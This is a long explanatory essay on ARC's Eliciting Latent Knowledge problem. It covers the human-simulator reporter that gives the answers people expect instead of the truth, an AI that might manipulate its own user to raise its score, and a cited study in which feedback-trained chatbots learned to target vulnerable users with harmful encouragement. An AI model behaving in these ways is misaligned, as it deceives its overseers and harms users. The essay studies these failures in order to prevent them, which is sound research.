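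One remedy would be to train the reporter to say when a question has no clear answer. ARC's basic training procedure does not teach this, because the people who write the training questions choose ones they think are unambiguous. Developers could add unclear cases and reward the reporter for saying that they are unclear. But some cases would be on the border between clear and unclear. If 1 person in 20 would deny that the people in the comfortable rooms were alive, it is debatable whether the question is unclear or that person is just being difficult. To learn where to draw this line, the reporter would have to go somewhat beyond the narrow problem, although it would not have to settle the unclear questions themselves.

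Nora could also stay within the narrow problem by asking about the changes that made the situation confusing. She may not know whether people with half-mechanical minds are alive, but she can get a clear answer to "Do these people think in the way people did last year?" If the answer were no, she would know to investigate before relying on any other answer. ARC's requirement that the reporter distinguish the ordinary story behind a scene from its rivals serves the same purpose. This approach would detect the comfortable rooms, because people have an ordinary story about how others think and the machines make it false. It would also flag the man who had chosen his brain repairs, so Nora would still have to tell welcome changes from alarming ones, perhaps by asking whether he had requested the operations and whether anyone had deceived him about them.

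The reporter does not strictly need to flag unclear questions. But if it can't, people have to ask about unusual changes every time they review a plan, and they have to think of the right questions. That would probably work for changes to bodies and brains, since people know roughly what to ask. It is less promising for slow changes to customs, language or beliefs, which have no obvious normal state for comparison. Even a careful questioner would see no sign of some harmful influences.

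### What counts as knowing the facts

ARC's idea of a clear answer relies on someone who knows what happened, but Charlie Steiner objected that "knowing all the facts" is not a single state. People cannot take in every fact at once, so somebody has to choose which facts to present, and in what order and words. These choices can change what people conclude.

Two friends of the man with the repaired brain may learn the same facts and disagree about whether he survived, without either making an obvious mistake. One first hears that he still tells the same bad jokes, and only later that his brain is artificial. This friend may conclude that he survived. The other first hears that surgeons removed the last of his living brain tissue, and then that a machine in his head now tells his jokes. This friend may conclude that he died.

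Christiano replied that ARC asks only that the AI avoid unambiguously bad answers. If a person could defensibly agree with the AI after some presentation of the facts, its answer was probably not unambiguously bad. He asked for a concrete case in which people might reach different judgments but a wrong answer from the AI would be catastrophic. He also pointed out that ELK never involves asking how good an outcome is. People may disagree about whether the diamond stayed in the room, but that is a different problem from disagreeing about what makes a future good.

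This standard suits the vault well, because it is hard to think of an honest way to present the robbery that would lead a sensible person to say the diamond was still on its pedestal. For the man with the repaired brain, both "alive" and "dead" would pass, so the standard permits either answer in exactly the cases that ARC sets aside. That is acceptable if people never have to rely on the answer, which again depends on the premise that basic questions stay clear when things go well.

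Steiner answered that people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, so some people's agreement with a plan does not show that it meets any particular standard. Running into such a case by accident might be tolerable, but an AI that searches for plans people will approve could push its proposals toward the limits of human judgment. Suppose people would wrongly approve only one plan in a million. Someone who considers ten plans will almost never encounter one of these, but a search through a billion will find about a thousand, and it will tend to pick one if the mistake makes people especially enthusiastic.

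Part of Christiano's reply still applies. Since the reporter only answers plain questions, the search cannot exploit a mistaken theory of value in its answers. He has said elsewhere that he looks for plainly wrong answers and doesn't generally think much about the complexity of human values. A plan that kills people cannot pass just by looking attractive if someone asks whether it kills people and the reporter answers honestly.

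But the search can still exploit the person who gives the scores. In the cake-making plan, that person hears the answers and scores each future. A plan could leave everyone alive and fed, reveal no problem under any question the scorer thinks to ask, and still score well by exploiting a weakness in the scorer's judgment. Christiano pointed Steiner to ARC's ideas about subtle manipulation, which are meant to give good outcomes even when the reporter's answers leave some things ambiguous, but agreed that many reasonable objections to them remained.

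## Harmful influences that narrow answers would not reveal

Suppose Nora watches a ten-second advertisement chosen for her by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, after plenty of thought, Nora decides that paperclips matter most and devotes her life to making them. At any point she could have asked the reporter whether she had eaten, whether anyone had threatened her and whether the people around her were real, and every answer would have been true and reassuring.

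ARC uses an advertisement like this as an example of subtle manipulation, which changes what people value without leaving anything they would recognize as wrong. ARC concedes that a narrow reporter would generally miss it. If Nora asks why she came to love paperclips, the reporter may answer "chance", just as it may answer "randomness" when asked why Bob said "7". The reporter can still distinguish a future where Nora is alive for reasons nobody understands from one where she is dead and a fake appears on camera. But it need not distinguish noise in her surroundings from a clever plan that works by means she could not follow.

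A plain question might expose this particular plan, since people understand what it means for a marketer to choose an advertisement to sell them something. But Nora would have to ask about the purpose behind everything she saw and heard for five years, and most of it would have some purpose. ARC's more exotic example is a virus that causes almost no symptoms and slowly changes a person's long-term values, and Nora would hardly know what to ask about that.

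Her conclusion also affects what the AI tries to achieve. If this later Nora were a judge in ARC's delegation chain, the AI would count a world full of paperclips as a success and help bring it about.

A more ambitious reporter could warn people of hidden influences, but ARC thinks the methods in its report probably cannot produce one. If there is no other way to deal with manipulation, ARC says, researchers may want to focus on methods that could be extended to the ambitious problem. ARC's case for starting with the narrow problem therefore depends partly on finding another way.

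### Averaging over possible selves

ARC's proposal does not involve asking the AI about manipulation, or even about whether Nora's neurons are full of tiny machines that could alter when the neurons fire but are doing little for now. It assumes that subtle manipulation is "rare by default" and happens only because someone selects their actions very carefully.

Before Nora watches any of the many advertisements she could see, she does not know how they would affect her values. She therefore has no strong preference among them, and would be equally willing to delegate to any of the versions of herself who had each watched a different one. If almost all of these versions think a world of paperclips would be bad, the AI can discount the one who disagrees, without anyone having to work out whether or how the advertisement changed her mind.

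ARC gives no formula, but a simple average conveys the idea. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements and only number 417 makes its viewer love paperclips. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) be the score out of 10 that the version who saw advertisement *i* would eventually give to outcome *x*. The AI then judges the outcome by

*S*(*x*) = (*s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *s*<sub>1000</sub>(*x*)) / 1000.

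Say that the paperclip lover gives a world of paperclips 10 and an ordinary world 0, while the other 999 versions give them 0 and 7. The paperclip world averages 0.01 and the ordinary world 6.993. The AI works toward the ordinary world, even if number 417 is the advertisement Nora really sees. (As in the delegation chain, every version has to score on the same scale, or one of them could dominate the average.)

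The same rule gives worse results in two other cases. The numbers in the table are again invented, and the scores follow the same pattern.

| What could vary | How the 1,000 versions divide | Average for the unusual outcome | Average for the ordinary outcome | Is the rule's choice a good one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement Nora sees | 1 wants a world of paperclips | 0.01 | 6.993 | Yes |
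| What a friend says to her | 1 hears a good argument and wants to close the octopus farms | 0.01 | 6.993 | No |
| The air she breathes | 3 stay sane, and 997 slowly go mad and want something bizarre | 9.97 | 0.021 | No |

### A good argument can be rare too

Wei Dai objected that influences people should welcome can also be rare. Suppose Nora has never thought about whether octopuses suffer. In one of 1,000 possible conversations, a friend gives her an excellent argument that they do, and it convinces her. The AI discounts her new view, just as it discounted the love of paperclips.

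The two cases have identical scores, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the friend from the marketer. Nora would have to supply other information. For example, she could say beforehand that she would rather become someone who has heard careful friends make their best arguments. ARC's rule averages only over versions that look equally good to her, so this preference could give more weight to the versions who had such conversations. But it would also give the marketer a reason to work through her friends. And she could not pick out the one conversation about octopuses unless she already knew what was good about it.

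Waiting might help as well. If Nora has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing the argument each evening, and stays convinced after hearing it, then about half of her possible versions will agree with it after 693 evenings and about 97 percent after ten years. But a random advertisement every evening would spread the love of paperclips just as fast if its effect were permanent. Waiting distinguishes the good argument from the advertisement only if the argument survives criticism and the advertisement's effect doesn't. The effects of most advertisements seem unlikely to survive criticism, but the marketer's was supposed to survive five years of thought.

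Christiano and Dai had already discussed persuasion in response to Christiano's essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). Christiano agreed that persuasion does not fit neatly under either deliberation or competition. People need to talk to one another to think well, but the same conversations let others compete for influence and manipulate them. He was not sure there was any clean answer and expected the problem to stay messy.

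They disagreed more about how much is at stake. Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value, for instance if people adopt bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock them in. Christiano guessed that about 10 percent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 percent to failures that are harder to avoid. Among the avoidable failures, he worried most about people locking in a bad view, and he was most inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

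Restricting such commitments would reduce the harm from the averaging rule's mistakes. If the AI discounts the argument about octopuses tonight, Nora can still hear it later, as long as nobody has permanently committed her to her present view. But the restriction does little for the octopuses in the meantime, and it doesn't help the AI identify which rare conclusions are good.

### When most versions go wrong

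The third case comes from ARC. People are adapted to air of a certain composition and pressure. Suppose a slight change in the air causes no obvious harm but gradually ruins their judgment. An outside observer might not notice, because by the time the damage has developed, its effects are too subtle and unfamiliar to look plainly wrong.

An AI that considers 1,000 kinds of air would then find that Nora stays sane in only three of them. Ordinary air is one of the three, but the averaging rule would treat it like the marketer's advertisement, as a special condition that leads to an unusual conclusion. It would treat madness as the correct result of careful thought. The table shows an especially bad case because it assumes that all 997 mad versions want the same thing. If they wanted different things, no single bizarre outcome might score well, but the three sane versions would still have almost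 no effect on the result.

ARC therefore treats the average only as a presumption that other arguments can overcome. One such argument is that a situation is the most similar to the conditions humans have lived in, and so the most likely to turn out well. The AI could try to keep people in conditions they are adapted to without knowing why strange air damages judgment. When it has to choose among new conditions, it could prefer the ones that seem closest to those.

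ARC is careful not to favor whatever would happen if nobody consulted the AI. In that case, Nora might watch the marketer's advertisement, number 417. The presumption in favor of familiar conditions does not extend to that advertisement, because nothing about human history makes it more natural than the other 999.

The presumption in favor of familiar influences doesn't fix the friend's argument either. People have always talked with friends, which is a reason to let Nora go on doing so, but all 1,000 conversations are familiar in that sense. It is also unclear how far to take the presumption. Reading and writing are recent in human history and have changed how people reason, yet few people would want an AI to protect them from books. ARC suggests going slowly where the AI is uncertain, by shielding people from some changes or by agreeing with other AI systems to make changes gradually.

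ARC regards this as a general challenge of rapid technological change more than an alignment problem. ARC also expects it to be easier to handle than manipulation because there is no intelligent opponent, so fairly simple reasoning and a cautious path may be good enough at first. This is plausible for air. But some new conditions, such as a new medium of communication, are created by people who profit from how they affect others, which makes the two problems harder to distinguish.

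### Imagining that someone else had chosen differently

The average over the advertisements requires the AI to consider all 1,000. If it compares only its own possible actions, such as locking the door or leaving it open, Nora may see advertisement 417 in every future it considers. Every version of her would then come to love paperclips, so the average would favor paperclips too. ARC therefore wants the comparison to include actions that an adversary could have taken.

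To find an action that works, an attacker has to predict the long-term effects of many possible actions. ARC hopes that an equally capable AI could make the same predictions and discover that, in most of the futures that look equally good to Nora, she does not value paperclips.

But it is hard to say what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Suppose a carefully written letter would have had the same effect as advertisement 417. If the advertisement had been unavailable, the marketer would have sent the letter. Then the most realistic answer is that Nora would have loved paperclips anyway. The remedy needs a less realistic answer, in which the marketer picks something without regard to its effect on paperclips. ARC does not explain how to make the AI imagine this marketer instead of the real one.

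Often the AI would be unable to list the options. It may know that somebody wants more paperclips and is good at influencing people, but not which advertisements they considered. It could still predict in a general way that Nora will probably end up wanting paperclips. ARC hopes the same general reasoning could predict what she would have wanted if the attacker had acted otherwise, and finds this plausible but far from certain.

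The difficulty arises with future copies of the AI as well as with enemies, because a powerful AI has to reason about those copies, and they will weigh options of their own. ARC thinks it fairly plausible that these counterfactual questions will remain open even after someone solves narrow ELK. It knows of no other approach to alignment that needs counterfactuals for similar reasons, so it cannot tell whether existing work on counterfactuals will help.

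This weakens the claim that narrow answers are enough. Nora needs true answers about her own future, and she also needs the AI to work out what she would have thought if other people had behaved differently. ARC acknowledges that getting the AI to answer such questions may be a step beyond ELK.

### Keeping the judges out of the world they judge

Manipulation could also come from Nora's own AI. Its task is to gain flexible influence for her, and it measures its success by predicting how happy future people will be with the result. Earning money in a competitive economy is hard, and it might be much easier to turn Nora into someone who is delighted with very little.

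Suppose one plan earns Nora a million dollars, and another earns her nothing but changes her so that she no longer minds. If the Nora in each future scores that future, the first might get 7 and the second 10, so the AI would choose to manipulate her.

ARC proposes separating the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. A Nora from some other possible future would score both plans, using today's AI to predict what would happen under each. She would learn that the second plan leaves her counterpart with no money, and might give it a 1. Making the counterpart easier to satisfy cannot raise this score, because the counterpart does not assign it. ARC describes the idea as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which it credits to 2018 work by Tom Everitt.

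Because of the separation, a plan gains nothing by changing the people it affects. The separation does not ensure that the outside judge judges well, and a marketer who had influenced every available judge could still corrupt the scores. The judge may also want different things from anyone in the world under review. If Nora's counterpart has thought carefully and chosen a simple life without money, a judge who values wealth may give that future an unfairly low score. ARC calls such complications serious, but thinks the basic idea can probably work.

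### Is covert influence rare or difficult?

Recent experiments on persuasion by AI give some evidence about ARC's assumption. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

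Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. People can see an open argument like this and question its claims. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side shifted opinions, but ordinary informational conversations had no measurable effect. This supports the idea that large shifts usually happen only when somebody tries to cause them.

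Much of current AI's power to mislead people also seems to come from false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory, and people rated them as more informative and collaborative than models that argued against it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory. A narrow reporter could identify the false claims, so it might expose much of this influence, but it would not help against someone who changed Nora's mind using only true statements.

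None of these chatbots was much like ARC's marketer, who predicts the effect of every advertisement over five years and picks the one that works. A typical covert message can be weak even if a few out of millions would be very powerful. The averaging rule is meant for that situation, so the eight-week experiment is encouraging about ordinary covert messages but gives little evidence about the best one a superhuman system could find. Opinions about one economic policy also differ from a person's deepest values.

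Two lines of evidence are less favorable to ARC. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users, without telling them to manipulate anyone. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, a chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage harmful behavior such as drug use, while it treated everyone else properly. The users were simulated and the main model was small, but the experiment shows that selection can happen through training, without a person planning it.

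This is a problem for the averaging rule because the manipulation, though rare across the population, might occur in almost every conversation a vulnerable user has with that chatbot. If the AI imagined 1,000 versions of that user, each in a slightly different conversation, most of them could receive the same bad encouragement. For the influence to look rare, the AI would have to imagine that the developers had trained the chatbot differently.

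Covert influence can also work without a long search. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some of them with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. The attitudes of those who used the assistant shifted toward its position. According to Scientific American, they tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warning them made no difference. The researchers deliberately chose which side the assistant favored, but they did not need to search through millions of messages to find a powerful one.

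People may even prefer an influence they object to. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* that AI assistance made writers seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the changes.

In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete experiments, points out that even small shifts could matter if a large population used the same biased model. The averaging rule cannot filter out an influence this common. If 990 of the 1,000 possible versions of Nora write with the same assistant and adopt its view, the AI will take that view as hers and discount the ten who wrote without the assistant.

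## Whether the narrow problem is easier to solve

A narrow reporter would miss an influence that reaches nearly everyone, so people may eventually need a more ambitious one. Christiano and colleagues would still start with the narrow problem. They think this is a sensible way to work whether or not narrow answers are enough for safety, and they suggest that most readers focus on this reason for starting there.

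The narrow problem may be easier to state and judge, so that researchers can agree on whether a proposed method fails. It may also be easier to solve, or it may be the right first step because work on it will help with later problems. ARC makes a good case that the narrow problem is easier to judge, and a reasonable case for starting with it. But ARC also spends much of its report explaining why nobody knows how to solve it.

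The narrow problem can't be harder than the ambitious one, since a reporter that answered every kind of question honestly would also answer the plain ones. But it could be almost as hard. If most of the difficulty is in getting a model to report where the diamond is, dropping the questions about value makes the problem only slightly easier.

### Questions that researchers can leave alone

ARC narrows the problem mainly because people can then tell when a method has failed. If a breaker shows that a method could produce a reporter that says the diamond is still there after a thief has taken it, anyone can see that the method has failed without needing a theory of value. But if the builder wants an ambitious reporter, and the breaker describes one that ranks a simple life without money below a rich one, researchers could argue at length about whether that counts as a failure and learn nothing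 about the training method.

ARC says it can at first set aside the complexity and possible incoherence of human values, the incentives of powerful optimizers, and the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it). It can also set aside milder forms of optimization, the design of an AI that reasons well about philosophy, theories of counterfactuals and decisions, and the definition of honesty.

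Some of these problems will probably come back, as ARC expects. The problem of counterfactuals already has, because ARC's remedy for manipulation depends on what Nora would have thought if the marketer had chosen differently. ARC argues that it's hard to solve such a problem, or even to know what would count as a solution, before meeting a concrete case that needs one. The marketer example is such a case, and researchers can see from it what they want a theory of counterfactuals to do, though it doesn't show them how to develop one.

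Many machine learning researchers doubt that theoretical work on alignment gets enough feedback to make progress. ARC shares much of this concern and relies on the game between builder and breaker for the feedback that proofs or experiments provide elsewhere. If ARC tries to make an idea more precise and can't, it counts that as a failure. The game works much less well on border cases, where the breaker can rarely win outright.

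### The first step and the steps after it

Starting with the narrow problem makes less sense if the methods that solve it can't be extended to the ambitious one, and ARC doubts that its own methods can be. This may be because a direct translator connects concepts that people already have to the predictor's computation, so it can't help where people have no concept, or where their concept doesn't settle the case.

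A solution to the narrow problem might help people work on the ambitious problem without solving any part of it. People who want to judge a strange plan need to know what it would do, and a reliable narrow reporter could provide much of that information. They would still need another way to judge the plan.

ARC simplifies the narrow problem further by focusing most of its report on ontology identification for a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A real predictor might do more complicated things, such as recognizing the machines in a room and then training a small model of its own to forecast how they move.

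Some of the facts the owner needs could then exist only inside that small model. To reach them, the reporter would have to train a second, inner reporter. But the simplest way to score well in training might be to train the inner reporter to give the answers people would expect, which would make it a human simulator too. ARC sees this as a later step that will probably build on the simpler case.

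ARC was "very uncertain" whether ontology identification, the simpler case, was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. It also distrusts research that assumes one part of the problem is solved in order to work on the other, since work on either part might miss the important difficulties. Separating narrow from ambitious elicitation could create the same problem. For instance, the argument that narrow answers are enough depends on ARC's answer to manipulation, which is outside the narrow problem.

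### Better labels for plain questions

Narrowing the questions does not remove the human simulator, which is wrong about undetectable tampering however simple the question is. ARC first tries to remove it with better training labels, starting by having a trusted person operate the vault.

The builder can also have AI assistants teach people more about the world, so that they can label more cases correctly. ARC assumes, generously, that the assistants are honest and do their work well. The breaker answers that this may take too much computation. For example, AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation. Since ARC wants a method that uses about as much computation as ordinary training, there may not be enough to teach people everything they need to know. A reporter that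 imitates the best-informed people possible within that limit would then pass every test, but fail when the vault's AI used something that even they didn't know.

The builder next uses imitative generalization to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions. But that picture may not describe the world in terms of diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the owner's question.

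ARC doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. It imagines aliens giving us the program that runs our universe, together with software that turns the program's output into a video of our lives. Working out such a program by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who were given it might match its parts to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. ARC wants to explain how people would recognize the right match for any model they might receive, but it can't yet.

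### Penalizing complexity

Since the labels don't favor the honest reporter, ARC tries to favor it in another way. A regularizer is a penalty added in training to favor one kind of model over others that fit the data equally well. Training then minimizes

(error in the answers) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The direct translator and the human simulator make equally few errors in training. Whichever has the smaller penalty therefore wins.

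Penalizing complexity seems promising. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, even if it only answers one question, whereas a direct translator only has to record how each human concept appears in the predictor's computation. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the translator may grow with the predictor.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose people use 10,000 concepts, and describing how each one relates to the others takes 100 numbers. The human simulator then needs 1 million numbers. Suppose also that the translator needs one number per concept for every 10,000 variables in the predictor, and that the question "Is the diamond in the room?" involves five concepts.

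| Variables in the predictor | Translator for all questions | Translator for the diamond question only | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 10 million | 5,000 | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 5 million | 1 million |

With the smallest predictor, the penalty favors the translator. With the middle-sized predictor, it favors the human simulator if a single reporter has to answer every question, but a reporter that answers only the diamond question can still be honest. With the largest predictor, the human simulator is smaller than the translator in both cases.

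In general, let *H* be the size of the human simulator, *k* the number of concepts in the question, *c* the cost per concept for each variable in the predictor, and *N* the number of variables. The translator is larger once

*N* > *H* / (*k* × *c*).

For the diamond question, this happens above 2 billion variables. Asking about fewer concepts makes *k* smaller and raises the threshold, but a large enough predictor will still exceed it. In this case, even an extremely narrow problem only delays the difficulty until predictors are larger.

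A reporter for one question could still be valuable. If people could trust it, they might train a general reporter and require it to agree with the single-question reporter. ARC mentions this possibility, but the counterexample also applies to the single-question reporter.

The Game of Life gives a more exact version. People in that world might describe an object by its size, how it moves and where it comes from, but the translator has to store the position of every cell in the object. That is easy for a five-cell glider. If objects had millions of cells, the translator's list would grow in proportion to the number of cells, while people's description of how the objects behave would grow more slowly.

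Reality contains only so much detail, and ARC admits that its physical examples aren't especially realistic. But it also thinks translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks, whose inner workings look quite complex.

### Penalizing computation time

A reporter's speed may be a better sign of honesty than its simplicity. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so the translator might only have to look up the result, while the human simulator has to compute everything a person would infer from the video.

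However, looking up the result takes a lot of computation if the predictor is big enough. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to check a great many of them to answer even a simple question. The human simulator's work needn't grow with the predictor if the training cases are easy for people to reason about, so it could become faster than the translator.

Harder training cases would not always help. If the answer depended on a message in an unbreakable code, neither reporter could read it, so the case would favor neither. Developers would need cases that are hard to work out from the video, easy to read off from the predictor, and still clear enough for someone to label correctly. ARC couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and saw much more reason for hope with this counterexample than with the earlier ones.

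Developers could also penalize the reporter for how far into the predictor's computation it has to read. If a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips, the translator can say "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether anyone will notice.

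The breaker changes the order of events. A very competent thief first tampers with the camera so that people will see nothing wrong, and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The tampering makes it clear what people will believe before it is settled whether the thief will go ahead. A reporter that stops at the first sign that either the diamond is safe or people will think so can then answer "yes" immediately. This reporter is faster than the honest one, but it is wrong if the theft goes ahead.

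Another penalty targets reporters that would work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal, and would produce nonsense with another. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way. But the human simulator could include a check that makes it talk nonsense unless it recognizes the predictor. If the predictor consists of a few physical laws applied to a vast number of atoms, it is easy to recognize but still big enough to make translation complicated. (A good predictor would also have to know how atoms are usually arranged into rooms and people, which is not simple, so ARC didn't regard this counterexample as completely settled.)

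### Penalizing inconsistent answers

If a reporter treats every case separately, comparing its answers across cases may reveal that they are unreliable. For example, two videos might be nearly identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. If the reporter mentions only the obvious tampering, it may be describing what people can see rather than what happened.

In a subtler example from ARC, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft, which it does 1 percent of the time. In another 1 percent of cases, the vault's actions tamper with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. In some cases, the vault reads one location in its memory again and again. People see nothing special in these repeated reads, but the predictor has learned that they can corrupt the camera, and it puts the chance of tampering at 49 percent. The diamond therefore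 looks safe in about half of these cases, while people would have expected it to look safe in only 2 percent.

The human simulator explains each safe-looking video as a person would. People think a successful defense and tampering are equally likely, so the simulator reports each about 25 percent of the time. It almost never reports both, because one is enough to explain the picture. If the two events were independent, they would occur together in about 6 percent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases, a successful defense in 1 percent and both in about 0.5 percent, which is what independence implies. A penalty on suspicious patterns like the human simulator's would therefore favor the translator.

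But the human simulator can adjust its answers in ways that hide the pattern. This requires information about which human expectations are wrong and in which direction, and checking this with the full predictor would take a lot of compute. A smaller model may be enough. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, a third model only twice the size of the human one could reveal many of the same mistakes with a tiny fraction of the compute.

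ARC suspects that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise checking for consistency would be enough to find the truth. It is less sure that cheating is always easy. In complexity theory, two witnesses who can't talk to each other can convince a questioner of far more than a single witness can, because it is hard for them to keep a false story consistent. A reporter with no information about which other cases the developers will compare is in a similar position. ARC calls its own argument against this penalty "very far from watertight".

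The penalties may still be useful on the models people actually build. If ARC had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails is most likely to fail by giving the answer people already believe, so an alarming and unexpected report deserves attention even if no other reporter agrees. Narrow questions suit this approach because "the camera has been tampered with" is clearly the alarming answer. It would be harder to decide which of several opinions about a borderline case should cause concern.

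### Forecasts and a prize

By the end of its report, ARC was no longer sure that the problem had a fundamental difficulty, and thought there might only be a series of technical difficulties with particular methods. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50 percent, and the chance that major progress would change ARC's whole picture within a year at 25 percent. His co-authors had different views, but as a group they were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward understanding why the problem is hard.

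These forecasts show that ARC expected work on the narrow problem to move quickly, as work on easily judged problems sometimes does. They don't imply that ARC thought the problem was easy, because it gave even odds that a solution exists, and the chance of finding one in time is lower than that.

To get more people involved, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for promising strategies. ARC announced in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. ARC reported that it received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

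No proposal received more than $20,000, although ARC had offered up to $50,000. After the first round, ARC planned to publish the proposals with counterexamples to them, so a proposal could win a prize without solving the problem. The contest is better evidence for ARC's claim about judging proposals than for any claim about solving the problem. ARC, a small organization, could assess nearly 200 proposals from outsiders by looking for a case where each one clearly failed. A similar contest on what people ought to value would have been much harder to run.

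### Explaining a model instead of sampling it

ARC has since dropped most of the methods in its 2021 report, but it kept one of the vaguest, which had excited it most at the time. Developers would tell the two reporters apart by finding the reasons their answers fit what people expect. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room now to be there a minute later, and both reporters' answers fit this expectation. The translator's answers fit because the predictor's computation keeps track of the diamond, while the human simulator's fit largely because it looks for stories that people would find consistent. But ARC couldn't yet define a "reason".

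The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next looked for a mathematical account. It released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. This work became known as the study of heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof. According to *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, these arguments generalize the idea of statistical independence, for example by treating part of a system as noise, or two parts as unrelated, until there is evidence otherwise.

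*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example from number theory about whether numbers typically have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 (2 × 2 × 3) has three. Each number scores +1 if its count is even and −1 if it is odd, and the task is to estimate the average score for all numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about 1.07 billion.

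Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 530 even cases and 470 odd ones, a surplus of 60. A pollster would divide the surplus by 1,000 and estimate the average at 0.06, assuming that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A heuristic argument starts from the presumption that even and odd are equally likely and that checking one number gives no information about the others. Its estimate is therefore the surplus divided by 1.07 billion, which is almost exactly zero. If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects there to be some further reason that could correct the estimate.

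The difference matters for a reporter because people have seen it answer only training questions. If they assume its other answers will be similar, they may accept a human simulator. ARC wants to estimate how a model will behave from how it works, so that good behavior in testing isn't enough by itself to conclude that the model will behave well elsewhere.

### Is detecting unusual reasons narrower still?

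Mechanistic anomaly detection, the subject of ARC's 2022 follow-up, would use such explanations to check whether a picture appears for the normal reason. Developers would first explain why the camera shows a diamond in ordinary cases. If a new plan led to the same picture but the explanation no longer held, the system would raise an alarm.

Anomaly detection requires less than narrow elicitation in one important way, since nobody has to translate "diamond" into the predictor's terms. People only need a measurement, such as the camera image, that is reliable in ordinary cases. But it also provides less information. An anomaly detector could only flag that the picture came about in a strange way, while a narrow reporter could report whether the thief had an accomplice, even if no sensor normally shows accomplices.

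It might also raise a false alarm over a new defense against theft, whereas a narrow reporter would report that the diamond is there, so the owner could approve the plan.

The narrower task hasn't turned out to be easier to state, either. In the 2026 account, the Alignment Research Center researcher writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for one. The researcher can't explain how it would work and suspects that no colleague can either, though many of them are still optimistic. With narrow ELK, people can at least recognize a clear failure, and ARC may have given up some of that advantage when it shifted its focus from a model's answers to the reasons behind them.

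### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as it should. In a 2025 post from the center, one of its researchers said that its conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest since they first interned there in 2022.

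Much of that progress concerns estimating what a network does without running it on samples. ARC now has a method that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does, when averaged over networks with random weights. The networks people use, however, have structure in their weights from training. ARC plans to watch a network during training, record this structure as it appears, and use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. Developers could then train the network to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch the training because somebody could, in principle, scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its weights about how it works.

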